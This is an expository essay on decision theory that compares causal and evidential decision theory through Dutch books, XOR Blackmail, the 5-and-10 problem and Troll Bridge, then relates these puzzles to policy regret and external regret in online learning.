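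He replies that the case is like Newcomb's problem. An observer who could see inside the boxes would find that each CDT agent first picks a box containing a debt, while each EDT agent first picks an empty one. Swapping reduces the CDT agents' loss from $100 to $60. This is the old defence that the predictor offered CDT agents less, and it is more plausible here than in the Adversarial Offer, where a buyer with an empty box would have been $1 better off declining. Still, the agent knows before taking any box that it will later pay $60, and that taking the next box at the start and keeping it would have brought it the same contents for free.

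However, the existence of a better plan isn't always a good criticism. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses a game in which the agent gets $100 if the predictor expected it to take one box and nothing otherwise, however many boxes it takes. The agent also bets on whether the prediction is accurate. Betting on accuracy wins $25 or loses $75, and betting on inaccuracy wins $75 or loses $25. Taking one box and betting on accuracy therefore pays $125 if the predictor expected one box and −$75 if it expected two. Taking both and betting on inaccuracy pays $175 or −$25, which is $50 more for each prediction. But against a good predictor, the first plan nearly always earns $125 and the second nearly always loses $25. EDT recommends the first plan, and few people would call its followers foolish for ending up richer. A Dutch book is a stronger criticism because the agent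 loses money in every case.

### Changing CDT to avoid the loss

A causalist agent could follow the plan it would have committed itself to on Monday, an approach Oesterheld and Conitzer call policy-CDT. A plan to buy nothing is better than paying $0.20, so the agent turns down the Monday offer and avoids the sure loss. It may still plan to buy a box on Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday and no plan made on Monday can change it. The original offer involves only one choice, so policy-CDT makes no difference there and the buyer still loses money on average.

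It is also hard to say when a problem starts. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On Thursday, the agent would want to commit to taking one box, because the commitment would affect the scan. So policy-CDT seems to recommend taking one box on Saturday if the problem starts on Thursday, but both boxes if it starts after the scan. And it isn't clear whose plan counts if the buyer's wife makes the Monday decision from their joint account.

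Another change is to let the buyer use several sets of probabilities at once and judge each option by its lowest expected value among them. If one set gives box 1 a 75% chance of being empty and another gives box 2 the same chance, each box has a lowest expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so he declines both. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is $1,000 better under every set, so he still takes both. Such an agent could also refuse Demski's side bet in Death in Damascus if, for each city, one of its sets made it nearly certain that Death is there. The drawback is that the agent may refuse two bets even though one of them must win. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but an agent following ordinary CDT loses money in the Adversarial Offer because it takes one of two such bets.

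### How much a Dutch book proves

Causalists can also admit the loss and ask why it matters. Before a predictor examines a CDT agent, the agent would pay to commit itself to taking only one box, but afterwards it would take both. Most philosophers don't think this change of mind refutes CDT. EDT agents change their minds too. If both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, an EDT agent would pay to commit itself to taking only one box before it sees the contents, but would take both after seeing them.

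Oesterheld and Conitzer think these cases differ from theirs because, between the two choices, the CDT agent loses its influence over the prediction and the EDT agent sees what is in the boxes. In their case, nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, and CDT's values change only because Tuesday's choice has become the present one. They add that Dutch book arguments are among the most influential reasons for maximising expected utility, so someone who accepts those arguments should have a reason for rejecting this one. They consider the Adversarial Offer a devastating counterexample to standard CDT.

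EDT does not always protect an agent from a sure loss. In 2015 Conitzer published a Dutch book against EDT agents based on the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a person may wake more than once without remembering earlier awakenings. Demski argues more narrowly that an EDT agent's earlier and later preferences agree whenever payoffs depend only on the actions the agent really takes. In such cases, an action matters only in the situation where the agent takes it, and the agent values it there the same way beforehand as when the time comes to act. This covers the original Newcomb's problem, but not counterfactual mugging or Wells's game with the light, where what the agent would do in one situation affects what happens in others.

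In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski concluded that counterfactual and conditional expectations should be equal, but he wasn't sure how much weight a Dutch book deserves. By 2020 he was saying explicitly that the argument did not favour EDT over CDT. The argument requires the two kinds of expectation to agree, and the bookmaker cannot exploit an agent whose counterfactuals meet that requirement.

### Eisenstat's change of view

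Demski reports in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that Eisenstat came to accept the Dutch book argument. Eisenstat had previously favoured the view that counterfactuals are subjective, as many people think probabilities are. On the subjective view of probability, a person may assign almost any probability to rain tomorrow, as long as the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1. Similarly, an agent could have almost any counterfactuals, including those that support taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as long as they met a few coherence conditions. One condition was that supposing something that is in fact true should lead only to truths.

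Dutch books are a standard way to argue for coherence conditions, so it makes sense that one could persuade somebody who thinks counterfactuals are subjective. Eisenstat could keep that view and add a requirement that counterfactuals agree with conditional expectations. Demski says that he and Eisenstat now mostly agree on a position of this kind. Demski is our only source for the change, and he doesn't say whether Eisenstat also stopped regarding games like matching pennies as unfair. Eisenstat could consistently accept the argument and still exclude such games from his theorem, because a player who refuses every side bet still can't score more than 0.

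## Actions the agent never takes

The requirement that counterfactuals match conditional expectations applies only to actions that the agent keeps taking at least occasionally. Demski calls this the major caveat to his argument, because both of his main reasons for the requirement depend on the agent taking the action.

One reason was that nobody should be able to correct the agent's estimates systematically. We correct an estimate for an action by comparing it with what the agent received when it took that action, so we can't do this for an action the agent never takes. The other reason was the Dutch book, which an agent avoids if it is sure it won't take the action.

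An agent's beliefs about the actions it never takes still matter, because they are often the reason it doesn't take them. Suppose a commuter always takes the bus, correctly expects a journey of 30 minutes, and believes that the train takes 40. Her neighbour always takes the train, correctly expects 25 minutes, and believes that the bus takes 35. Neither is ever surprised, so each can keep making the same choice for life.

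A timetable would settle the commuters' disagreement. But EDT and CDT agents can differ in the same way even when both know exactly how a game works, because they disagree about how to suppose that an agent does something it won't do.

### XOR Blackmail

Demski's example is XOR Blackmail, in which a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites. If it is true, she will lose $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether it is true, and also predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if he sent her a letter demanding it. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares give, he never makes a mistake. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true ("XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of the two"):

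- The house has no termites, and she will pay.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay.

He explains this rule in the letter. Once she has received it, only two of the four combinations are possible:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | Impossible, given the letter | Loses $1,000 |
| She refuses | Loses $1,000,000 | Impossible, given the letter |

For EDT, paying is worth −$1,000 and refusing is worth −$1,000,000, so an EDT agent pays. For CDT, let p be the agent's present probability that the house has termites:

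U(pay) = −$1,000,000 × p − $1,000

U(refuse) = −$1,000,000 × p

Refusing is better by $1,000 at every value of p, since paying doesn't remove termites. A CDT agent therefore refuses.

Both agents forecast their losses accurately. An EDT agent that knows it will pay expects to lose $1,000, and does. A CDT agent that knows it will refuse can infer from the letter that it has termites, so it expects to lose $1,000,000, and does. (Demski writes that both expect to escape the disaster, which is wrong about the agent that refuses, but his point depends only on the forecasts being accurate.) The agents disagree about the option each rejects. The EDT agent associates refusing with termites, while the CDT agent thinks that if it had paid, it would still have termites and would also have lost $1,000. More letters wouldn't settle this, because neither agent ever tries the option it rejects.

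The case comes from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), where the victim is a program that trades shares. The program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the blackmailer demands $100 million. A program that would pay receives the message whenever there is no scandal, so it loses an average of 0.004 × $150 million + 0.996 × $100 million = $100.2 million. A program that would refuse loses an average of 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million.

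In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) use XOR Blackmail against EDT instead of the smoking case because the tickle defence doesn't work in XOR Blackmail. A homeowner who follows EDT will pay even if she knows everything about her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares add that ratifiability doesn't help either, since an EDT agent that is sure it will pay still prefers paying.

Demski does not treat this case as evidence against his view that a rational agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations agree. To decide whether to send the letter, the predictor must work out what the homeowner would do on receiving it, even if he never sends it. In effect, he runs a copy of her with a false input, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a copy of the agent in her real situation. The homeowner's payoff depends on what she would do in circumstances that may never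 arise, as an agent's does in counterfactual mugging. Demski thinks such problems call for updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it observed anything. Alternatively, the homeowner could doubt her senses, since she might be the simulated copy.

The figures for the trading program fit this diagnosis. Before any message arrives, EDT itself recommends a policy of refusing, because that policy loses $0.6 million rather than $100.2 million. EDT goes wrong only when it is applied again after the message arrives.

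A defender of CDT may doubt the diagnosis, since CDT gets the right answer without considering policies. But Soares and Fallenstein also describe Counterfactual Blackmail, which CDT gets wrong. A blackmailer can release a computer virus that will cost the program at least $150 million unless it pays him $100 million within a day. He will release the virus only if he is quite sure the program will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so a CDT agent pays. The blackmailer foresees this and releases the virus. An EDT agent that has seen the virus would pay for the same reason. Both rules can therefore fail in problems about unsent letters and unreleased viruses, which supports Demski's decision to treat such problems separately. But he offers this as an intuition, and it doesn't fill the gap in his argument, because the same gap appears in problems without predictors.

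### The 5-and-10 problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and its choice affects nothing else. The agent is a deterministic program that knows its own code and is certain it will take the $5. It therefore assigns zero probability to taking the $10, which leaves the conditional expectation for that action undefined. The agent can assign that expectation any value without contradicting its other beliefs. If the value is below $5, the agent takes the $5, which confirms its belief that it would, and it never learns that taking the other note would have earned it $10. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the general point to Wolfgang Spohn, who observed in 1977 that suitably extreme beliefs can lead an EDT agent to choose any action.

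CDT has no such difficulty, because it evaluates each action as if something outside the agent had set it, whatever the program would have done. But Jessica Taylor points out in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* that in a deterministic world, such an intervention would break a physical law, which might have consequences besides the change of action.

An agent that reasons by mathematical proof can end up with the $5 without starting from any odd belief. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains this using Löb's theorem, which is about formal systems that can describe their own proofs, such as ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true", it can prove the claim itself. Let P be the claim "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". The argument runs as follows:

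1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of P.
2. Taking the 5 then looks better, so the agent takes it.
3. The agent gets 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true as well, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the 10.
4. So if P is provable, P is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

An agent that searches long enough can find this proof, and it then takes the $5. *Embedded Agency* calls the proof spurious, since not taking the $10 is the only reason the agent concludes that the $10 is worth little.

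An agent that gives the $10 some small probability has a defined conditional expectation for it, but can still choose badly. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a choice between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what it would have done, and the agent must then pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. If an EDT agent almost always takes the $1, then whenever it takes the $100, a ray has probably hit it. It accurately expects about $100 − $1,000 = −$900 from taking the $100, so it keeps taking the $1 when it could have had $100.

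### Why experience doesn't correct the belief

Scott Garrabrant shows in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that even an agent that learns, using a logical inductor, may never discover what the $10 is worth, because it can't observe the outcomes of actions it doesn't take.

A logical inductor works like a betting market. Simple programs called traders buy and sell claims, the prices serve as probabilities, and traders that bet well become richer and gain more influence over prices. Garrabrant imagines a trader that starts with most of the money and spends it on conditional bets, which the market refunds if their conditions turn out false. It bets that the agent will get 5 if it takes the 5, and something worse if it takes the 10. Given these prices, the agent takes the 5. The trader was right about the 5 and gets a refund on the 10, so it loses nothing and can place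 the same bets in the next round. Other traders may value the 10 more accurately, but they don't have enough money to move the price.

In the comments, some readers pointed out a simple fix for this particular example. The payoff is just the amount on the note, so the agent can prove what each note is worth, and an inductor that gives probability 1 to everything already proved would choose correctly. But the agent is supposed to handle problems where it can't prove the payoffs and has to generalise from experience. Another reader suggested funding extra traders to keep the probability of every action above some minimum. This doesn't help, because the bad trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the 10, whatever probability the market gives it.

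Exploration would make the agent take the 10 sometimes, but Garrabrant thinks it is a flawed solution because the agent may try actions that look dangerous, and others may not respond to an experiment as they would to a considered choice. The learning agent in Agent Simulates Predictor lost its reward for the second reason, and an EDT agent can similarly learn to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it.

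### Taylor's limit

Taylor looked for a way to get the benefits of exploration without exploring. She noticed that the agent's certainty about taking the $5 is extremely unstable, because if it assigns any nonzero probability to taking the $10, its conditional expectation for the $10 becomes exactly 10. So we can define the expectation at zero probability as its limit as the probability shrinks to zero, which is also 10.

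To make this precise, Taylor uses an imaginary device called a conditional oracle. It answers questions such as "Given that this program outputs 1, is the probability that the agent succeeds above or below 60%?" The programs may consult the oracle themselves, so its answers must be accurate about a world that those answers help to shape. Taylor proves that a suitable probability distribution over oracles always exists, even if all probabilities conditional on impossible events must be limits of well-defined ones. An EDT agent that uses such an oracle always takes the $10. Taylor calls this theory COEDT and compares it to "trembling-hand" equilibrium in game theory, an equilibrium that can still arise as players' mistakes become ever rarer.

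If the construction works in general, 5-and-10 is a different kind of problem from the scary doors, because an agent can get the $10 by reasoning alone but has to open a door to learn what is behind it.

COEDT has shortcomings even as a version of EDT. To choose among three options, Taylor's agent makes a series of two-way choices, each time either taking an option or passing control to a later part of itself. If the earlier part expects the later one to choose badly, it never passes control on, so the later part never gets a reason to choose well. Taylor first argued that the limits in COEDT's definition prevent this, but later added a note that they sometimes don't.

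A limit also supplies the missing number, but that number may not be sensible. In the cosmic-ray problem, suppose a ray hits the agent once in a million choices and the agent explores once in a billion. Nearly every time it ends up with the $100, a ray is the reason. As exploration becomes rarer, the expectation given that it holds the $100 gets closer to −$900, so taking the limit doesn't remove the mistake. An agent can avoid the mistake by conditioning on what its program outputs before any ray strikes. Rays are then equally unlikely whichever note the program selects, and selecting the $100 is worth almost $100. Taylor's oracle conditions on the outputs of programs, so whether it avoids the mistake depends on whether we treat a ray as changing the output or as happening afterwards.

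XOR Blackmail similarly depends on what the predictor can foresee. If he foresees even the homeowner's random choices, paying always goes with a termite-free house, however rarely she pays, and in the limit EDT still recommends paying. If he foresees only her strategy, he is occasionally wrong about what she does. If she mostly refuses, he writes only when she has termites, and if she mostly pays, he writes only when she has none. Either way, paying would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing, so an EDT agent that knows its own strategy refuses, as a CDT agent does. This version satisfies Demski's four assumptions, including the one that nothing except the agent's decision influences its action.

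Demski also points out that Taylor's construction specifies what an EDT agent should expect from actions it never takes, but doesn't show that a counterfactual-based agent must expect the same. We could require the counterfactual-based agent, like the EDT agent, to be a limit of agents that randomise. Demski's earlier arguments would then push it towards the same actions as EDT. He thinks this would have some force if someone justified the requirement, but he has no justification for it.

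### Troll Bridge

COEDT shows one way to deal with the spurious proof. Another is the chicken rule, under which an agent that becomes certain it won't take an action immediately takes it. Unless its reasoning is inconsistent, the agent can't prove that it will leave the $10 behind, because such a proof would make it take the $10. Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a problem, devised by Eisenstat, in which the chicken rule leads to a new spurious proof.

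An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. It gets 10 if it crosses safely, 0 if it stays on its own side, and −10 if the troll blows up the bridge. The troll does this only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the version designed for EDT, the agent gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove and probability 0 to whatever it can refute. It follows these rules:

- If it is certain that it won't cross, it crosses.
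- If it is certain that it will cross, it doesn't.
- Otherwise, it does whatever has the higher conditional expectation, and stays put if there is a tie.

The troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. An agent with consistent reasoning never does this, since it would have to be certain of not crossing and then cross. So if it crossed because crossing looked better, the bridge would hold and it would get 10. But the agent can reason as follows:

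1. Suppose I can prove that if I cross, I get −10.
2. I then value crossing at −10 and staying at 0.
3. If I cross anyway, it isn't because crossing looks better, so the chicken rule must have made me cross.
4. The troll then blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if I can prove that crossing gets me −10, crossing does get me −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing gets me −10.

The last line no longer depends on the supposition in the first. The agent is now certain that the troll will blow up the bridge if it crosses, so it doesn't cross.

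The argument against crossing doesn't depend on the size of the loss or on how confident the agent is that its reasoning is consistent, so the agent isn't weighing a risk. Even if an explosion lost it only 0.000001, the agent would give up 10 to avoid it. Demski adds that the agent doesn't have to know every consequence of its beliefs, as long as it accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. A version that learns with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each trip, then discover the proof and never cross again.

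EDT leads to this result because it treats an action as information to add to what the agent already knows. If the agent has proved that crossing brings −10, then adding "I cross" to its knowledge gives −10. A counterfactual-based agent can block the argument at step 2, because its estimate of what would happen if it crossed doesn't have to follow from the proof. Eisenstat proposed the problem as an argument for counterfactual-based theories. Demski considers it the real smoking lesion, since the agent avoids a harmless action because taking it would be a symptom of something wrong inside the agent.

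In the original version, the agent acts only on proofs, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent. Demski accepts that this agent shouldn't cross, since it can't prove that arithmetic is consistent. But he argues that it shouldn't be certain of an explosion, or reason as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

A commenter thought the reasoning was perfectly sane, because an agent that has to prove things before acting would be malfunctioning if it crossed. Demski answers that a chess player has to judge a move by working out what would follow from it. If she starts from "I would have to be mad to play this, so I'd play the rest of the game badly too", she may reject a good move that seems mad only because she rejects it. This is a strong reply in the EDT version, where an agent that crossed because it judged the odds to be good would get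 across.

### Testing whether the agent or the problem is at fault

Someone who blames the environment could say that Troll Bridge is another unfair problem. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes two questions for distinguishing the real problem from imitations:

- Does the agent fail whatever it believes at the start, or only if it starts with certain beliefs?
- When failure is inevitable for this kind of agent, is there still a way out that it could simply take?

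Demski applies the questions to agents that learn only from rewards and don't reason about proofs. Suppose a troll blows up the bridge whenever such an agent crosses as an experiment. An agent that starts out believing the bridge is dangerous will cross only to experiment, and each explosion will confirm its belief. But an agent that starts out believing the bridge is safe will cross because it expects to benefit, and it will keep crossing safely forever. Failure depends on the agent's starting beliefs, so Demski sees the case as a warning about exploration rather than a version of Troll Bridge.

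The troll could also blow up the bridge if the agent has no record of successful crossings to justify its confidence. No agent could then cross safely, whatever its starting beliefs, because a safe crossing would require a record that only earlier safe crossings can provide. Demski sees nothing wrong with an agent that avoids this bridge, just as there is nothing wrong with keeping one's hand out of a fire.

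Demski doesn't apply these questions to matching pennies, but they are relevant there too. Without an opt-out, no agent can score above 0 against a perfect opponent. With an opt-out worth 1/4, a counterfactual-based agent that holds the opponent's coin fixed still plays, regardless of what it believes about the coin. It gets 0, although it could get 1/4 by declining.

| Problem | Does failure depend on starting beliefs? | Is there a way out? | What is at fault |
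|---|---|---|---|
| Troll Bridge, for an EDT agent with the chicken rule | No | Yes, cross because crossing looks good | The agent |
| Troll that punishes exploration | Yes | Yes, for an agent that starts out confident | Exploration |
| Troll that also demands a record of success | No | No | The problem |
| Matching pennies | No | No | The problem |
| Matching pennies with an opt-out of 1/4 | No | Yes, decline | The agent |

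On these tests, Eisenstat's description suits the game without the opt-out, and Demski's suits the game with it.

We should be careful when asking whether the agent has a way out, because "the agent could simply cross" is a claim about what would happen if it did something it doesn't do. A causalist might say that the agent also had a way out in matching pennies, even if the opponent had already put down his coin, since it could have shown the other side. We can avoid this dispute by asking whether any agent does better. Some agents decline and get 1/4, and some with different reasoning would cross the bridge and get 10, but no agent beats a perfect opponent at matching pennies.

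This makes Demski's standard stricter than Yudkowsky and Soares's. If two agents cross the bridge for different reasons, the troll can treat them differently, so the payoffs depend on the agent's algorithm. An EDT agent's failure at the bridge would therefore not count against it in Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison. Demski counts it anyway, because the troll punishes only crossings that the agent itself would consider mistakes.

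### Agreement without computing one from the other

Demski had argued that an agent that uses counterfactual expectations is open to a Dutch book if they differ from its conditional expectations, but also that an agent that simply uses conditional expectations refuses to cross the bridge. In 2021 he proposed a compromise, in which counterfactuals come to agree with conditional expectations but the agent doesn't compute them from conditional expectations.

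Demski contrasts this with what he calls permissive CDT, which resembles the subjective view of counterfactuals that Eisenstat used to hold. It has no chicken rule, so agents explore only when they think the information is worth it. Demski rejects it because of the Dutch book. His own proposal, restrictive CDT, adds enough constraints to make the two kinds of expectation converge where the agent gets good feedback. The constraints must not force the expectations to be equal at every moment, or the proof about the bridge would work again.

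This small amount of freedom matters in the troll bridge problem. Suppose an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations are both 10 for crossing and both 0 for staying. A bookmaker can't exploit the agent, because the two expectations agree. Now suppose, as in the first step of the troll argument, that the agent can prove crossing gets it −10. Under that supposition, its conditional expectation for crossing drops to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. So it may cross because crossing looks good, and the troll then leaves the bridge alone. The agent can no longer show that a proof of disaster would lead to disaster, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and the proof never appears. Its conditional expectation for crossing therefore stays at 10 as well, and the two expectations differ only under a supposition that turns out to be false.

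One could redesign the troll to blow up the bridge whenever an agent's two expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish every agent that doesn't choose as EDT does, and that EDT agents don't cross either, so no agent could avoid the problem.

This example assumes that the agent already has the right expectations. The harder task is to explain how it would learn them, and Demski illustrates the difficulty with a small Newcomb's problem. The transparent box holds $1, and a perfect predictor puts $10 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that one. Under a physical hypothesis, the content of the opaque box stays fixed when we vary the agent's choice. Under a logical hypothesis, it varies with the choice. Suppose the agent mostly believes the physical hypothesis, thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both, and then takes one:

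| Payoff if the agent were to take | Physical hypothesis, before the choice | Logical hypothesis | What the agent believes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $5 | $10 | $10 |
| Both boxes | $6 | $1 | $11 |

The agent has seen the $10, so it believes the payoff for one box was $10. The physical hypothesis implies that it would have had $11 if it had taken both, and nothing it observes can contradict this. A trader that backs the logical hypothesis might buy a claim on the one-box payoff for $5 and sell one on the two-box payoff for $6. It gains $5 on the first claim and loses $5 on the second, which settles at $11. If the agent takes both boxes instead, the trader loses $5 on the first claim and gains $5 on the second. The trader makes no profit in either case, although the logical hypothesis is always right about the action the agent takes. Demski leaves open whether some cleverer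 trader could profit.

Eisenstat once defended the physical hypothesis in this case. He argued that an agent might reasonably suspect that the predictor rewards taking one box only when the agent does it as an experiment, and would stop if the agent did it for the money. Demski agrees that such an agent can't learn otherwise, but he doesn't want a learning method that favours this suspicion forever.

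A market could solve the problem by refunding bets on untaken actions. The trader would then keep its $5 gain whichever choice the agent made, and the logical hypothesis would gradually win. But logical inductors build ordinary conditional bets from claims such as "the agent crosses and gets −10", and a proof about crossing changes what those claims are worth, which brings back the bridge problem. Demski therefore wants a new kind of bet that is refunded when the agent doesn't take the action, but whose price needn't follow every proof. This would mean abandoning the usual ratio definition of conditional probability in some cases where the ratio exists. The agent would probably also need the chicken rule again, though Demski thinks it would be harmless here because the agent could still cross for a good reason.

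Demski had not constructed such bets, or any other set of constraints that does what restrictive CDT needs. He wrote that he was less confident than usual because he hadn't worked out a detailed theory. He had a consistent example at the bridge and a list of open problems, including working out how the theory would deal with XOR Blackmail and proving a tiling result for agents of this kind that might face Newcomb's problem.

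Demski later took up tiling directly in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), which sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility and studies several versions of updateless decision theory. This work bears on the problems he had set aside with XOR Blackmail, but it is a different task from building the restricted counterfactuals he proposed in 2021.

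## What each reading asks of an agent's designer

A designer who blames the environment specifies which environments the agent is for, proves that it does well in them, as in Eisenstat's theorem, and accepts that it may score poorly elsewhere. A designer who blames the counterfactuals has to keep the agent from continuing to expect 1/2 from a move that always yields 0. Researchers in online learning, who study algorithms that improve as they play, make a similar choice when they decide how to score an algorithm against an opponent that reacts to it.

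### External regret and policy regret

External regret compares a learner's total with what the best single option would have earned against the opponent's actual moves. Policy regret compares it with what the best single option would have earned if the learner had used it from the start and the opponent had responded. Arora, Dekel and Tewari defined policy regret in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) because they thought external regret, the standard measure, lost much of its meaning against opponents that adapt.

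For matching pennies, let w(a, b) be 1 if the coins a and b differ and 0 if they match. Write b(t) for the side the opponent shows in round t, and b*(a) for the side it would show if the agent always showed a. If the agent earns a total of W over n rounds, then:

External regret = (highest total of w(a, b(t)) for any fixed a) − W

Policy regret = (highest total of w(a, b*(a)) for any fixed a) − W

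If the agent shows heads in k of the n rounds, the opponent shows heads in the same k rounds. Against those coins, always showing tails would have won k rounds and always showing heads would have won n − k. The two totals add up to n, so at least one of them is n/2 or more. The agent won nothing, so its external regret is at least n/2. Its policy regret is 0, because an opponent facing constant heads would have shown heads every time.

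An opt-out of 1/4 gives the agent a third option that would have earned n/4. The table's last row assumes the opponent puts down a coin even in rounds when the agent declines.

| What the agent does for n rounds | Total earned | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays, with no opt-out available | 0 | at least n/2 | 0 |
| Plays, with an opt-out of 1/4 | 0 | at least n/2 | n/4 |
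| Declines, with an opt-out of 1/4 | n/4 | at least n/4 | 0 |

No agent can keep external regret low in this game, so a designer who uses that measure has to exclude the game from any guarantee. Policy regret uses a different counterfactual, so a designer who switches to it can include the game. The environment view's case for excusing a score of 0 also relies on policy regret, but that measure doesn't excuse turning down the opt-out.

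The figure of n/2 depends on what the definition of regret holds fixed. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, define external regret by holding fixed the opponent's response to the learner's real policy, which gives n/2. In the 2012 definition, the payoff can depend on the learner's current move as well as its earlier ones. If the payoff function includes an opponent that copies the current move, changing the move also changes the coin, and external regret is 0. Eisenstat's setting was similarly ambiguous about whether the opponent predicts the coin or sees it.

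Arora and colleagues object that external regret compares the learner with something that could never happen, since the opponent would have to react to one sequence of moves while the learner played another. An algorithm can also get low external regret by making the alternatives look bad. Suppose that whenever the learner chooses a certain option, the opponent makes every option equally bad in the next round. A learner that keeps choosing that option will do badly, but by this measure every alternative does just as badly, so its regret hardly grows.

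They also describe an opponent that exploits EXP3, a popular algorithm that chooses at random and adjusts its probabilities after each round. The opponent runs the same calculations and assigns each option a loss equal to the probability EXP3 gives it. The probabilities then even out, as the learning agent's did in matching pennies. With two options, EXP3 loses about 1/2 a round, whereas a player who always chose the same option would lose almost nothing on average in the long run.

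Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, argue that policy regret and external regret can be incompatible. In their example, a move pays 1/2 if it repeats the player's last two moves, 1 if those two were the same and the new move is different, and 0 if those two differed. A player who never changes earns 1/2 a round. No plan averages more, because each payoff of 1 makes the next round pay 0. But with the past held fixed, the other move would have paid 1 in every round, so the player's external regret is about n/2 over n rounds.

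They claim that any sequence with low regret of one kind has high regret of the other. The example doesn't seem to support a claim this strong, because a player who repeats the pattern A, A, B, B gets 1 and 0 alternately, averages 1/2, and has low regret of both kinds. It does show that a player can do as well as possible and still have high external regret. They also prove that the conflict disappears when both players use learning algorithms that react only slightly to a few changed moves. A perfect predictor doesn't meet this condition, because its coin changes whenever the agent's does.

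### Which opponents a guarantee can cover

A designer who adopts policy regret still has to specify a class of environments, because the 2012 paper proves that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Suppose a learner has probability p of opening with heads. An opponent can remember the first move and, if it was heads, make the learner lose every later round no matter what it plays. Over n rounds the learner loses about pn on average, whereas it would have lost nothing by always showing tails. Its external regret is 0, because no later move could have helped.

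If the opponent remembers only the last m moves, the learner can play in batches. It chooses an option, repeats it for more than m rounds, and treats the average result as a single observation. Only the first m rounds of each batch reflect the opponent's reaction to earlier choices, so the average mostly reflects how the opponent responds to the current one. With a fixed number of options, policy regret over n rounds then grows roughly as n^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 over a million rounds, or 0.01 a round.

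Nguyen-Tang and Arora extend the analysis to games with many steps, in which the learner chooses a policy for a whole game and the opponent responds to it. An example is a government that sets taxes for citizens who may move away. Their results amount to a list of what a designer has to assume:

| The opponent | What the designer can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Remembers every past policy | Nothing useful, since policy regret can grow in proportion to the number of games |
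| Has a short memory but may change how it responds | Learning can take a number of games that grows exponentially with their length |
| Has a short memory and a fixed way of responding | Learning can take about as many games as there are policies |
| Also responds similarly to similar policies | Policy regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of games |

The number of policies matters because it can be enormous. A game with two moves, ten possible situations and five steps has 2^50 deterministic policies, or about a quadrillion. Matching pennies with an opt-out has only three. An opponent that always matches also responds in a fixed way, so an algorithm can learn to decline by trying the three policies and comparing their results. Low policy regret can therefore be easy to achieve in a game that is unfair in Eisenstat's sense.

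### Learning only from payoffs received

A designer can also avoid assigning payoffs to moves the agent didn't make. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) describe such an agent in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. Its many hypotheses each recommend an option and promise a payoff. In each round the agent holds an auction among them, where none can bid more than its budget. The agent follows the winner's recommendation, deducts the promised payoff from the winner's budget, and adds the actual payoff. It also gives every hypothesis a small allowance, so that each gets further chances.

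They apply the theory to the Simplified Adversarial Offer. An agent can take a sure 1/2, or a risky option that pays 1 if the agent would take the sure payment in this problem and 0 otherwise. This is close to Demski's game with the opt-out raised to 1/2. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and predicts a payoff of 1/2. The payoff always matches that prediction, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only a limited number of times, and the agent's own estimate of its payoff must eventually stay at 1/2 or above. The theory also forbids the agent to overestimate its payoffs on average. The agent must therefore earn an average of 1/2 a round, which it can do only by taking the sure payment in almost every round.

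An agent that minimised external regret would do worse. If it takes the sure payment in a share x of rounds, it earns x/2 a round. With each round's payoffs held fixed, it would have earned x a round by always taking the risky option and 1/2 by always taking the sure payment.

| Share of rounds taking the sure 1/2 | Average earned | External regret per round | Policy regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
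| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent minimises external regret by taking the sure payment half the time, but it then earns only half of what was available. Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rational agents must minimise regret, partly because doing so can reduce their earnings.

Under this theory, if some option always guarantees at least L and the agent can easily identify it, the agent provably averages at least L in the long run. In matching pennies with an opt-out worth 1/4, it therefore averages at least 1/4. The theory also agrees with EDT in Newcomb's problem, where the agent learns to take one box.

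These guarantees apply only in the long run, so the theory can't guide a single decision. The agent must also keep testing hypotheses that predict a higher reward than it expects, which is harmless in matching pennies but not in a corridor of scary doors. The agent also needs somewhat more computing power than the hypotheses it tests.

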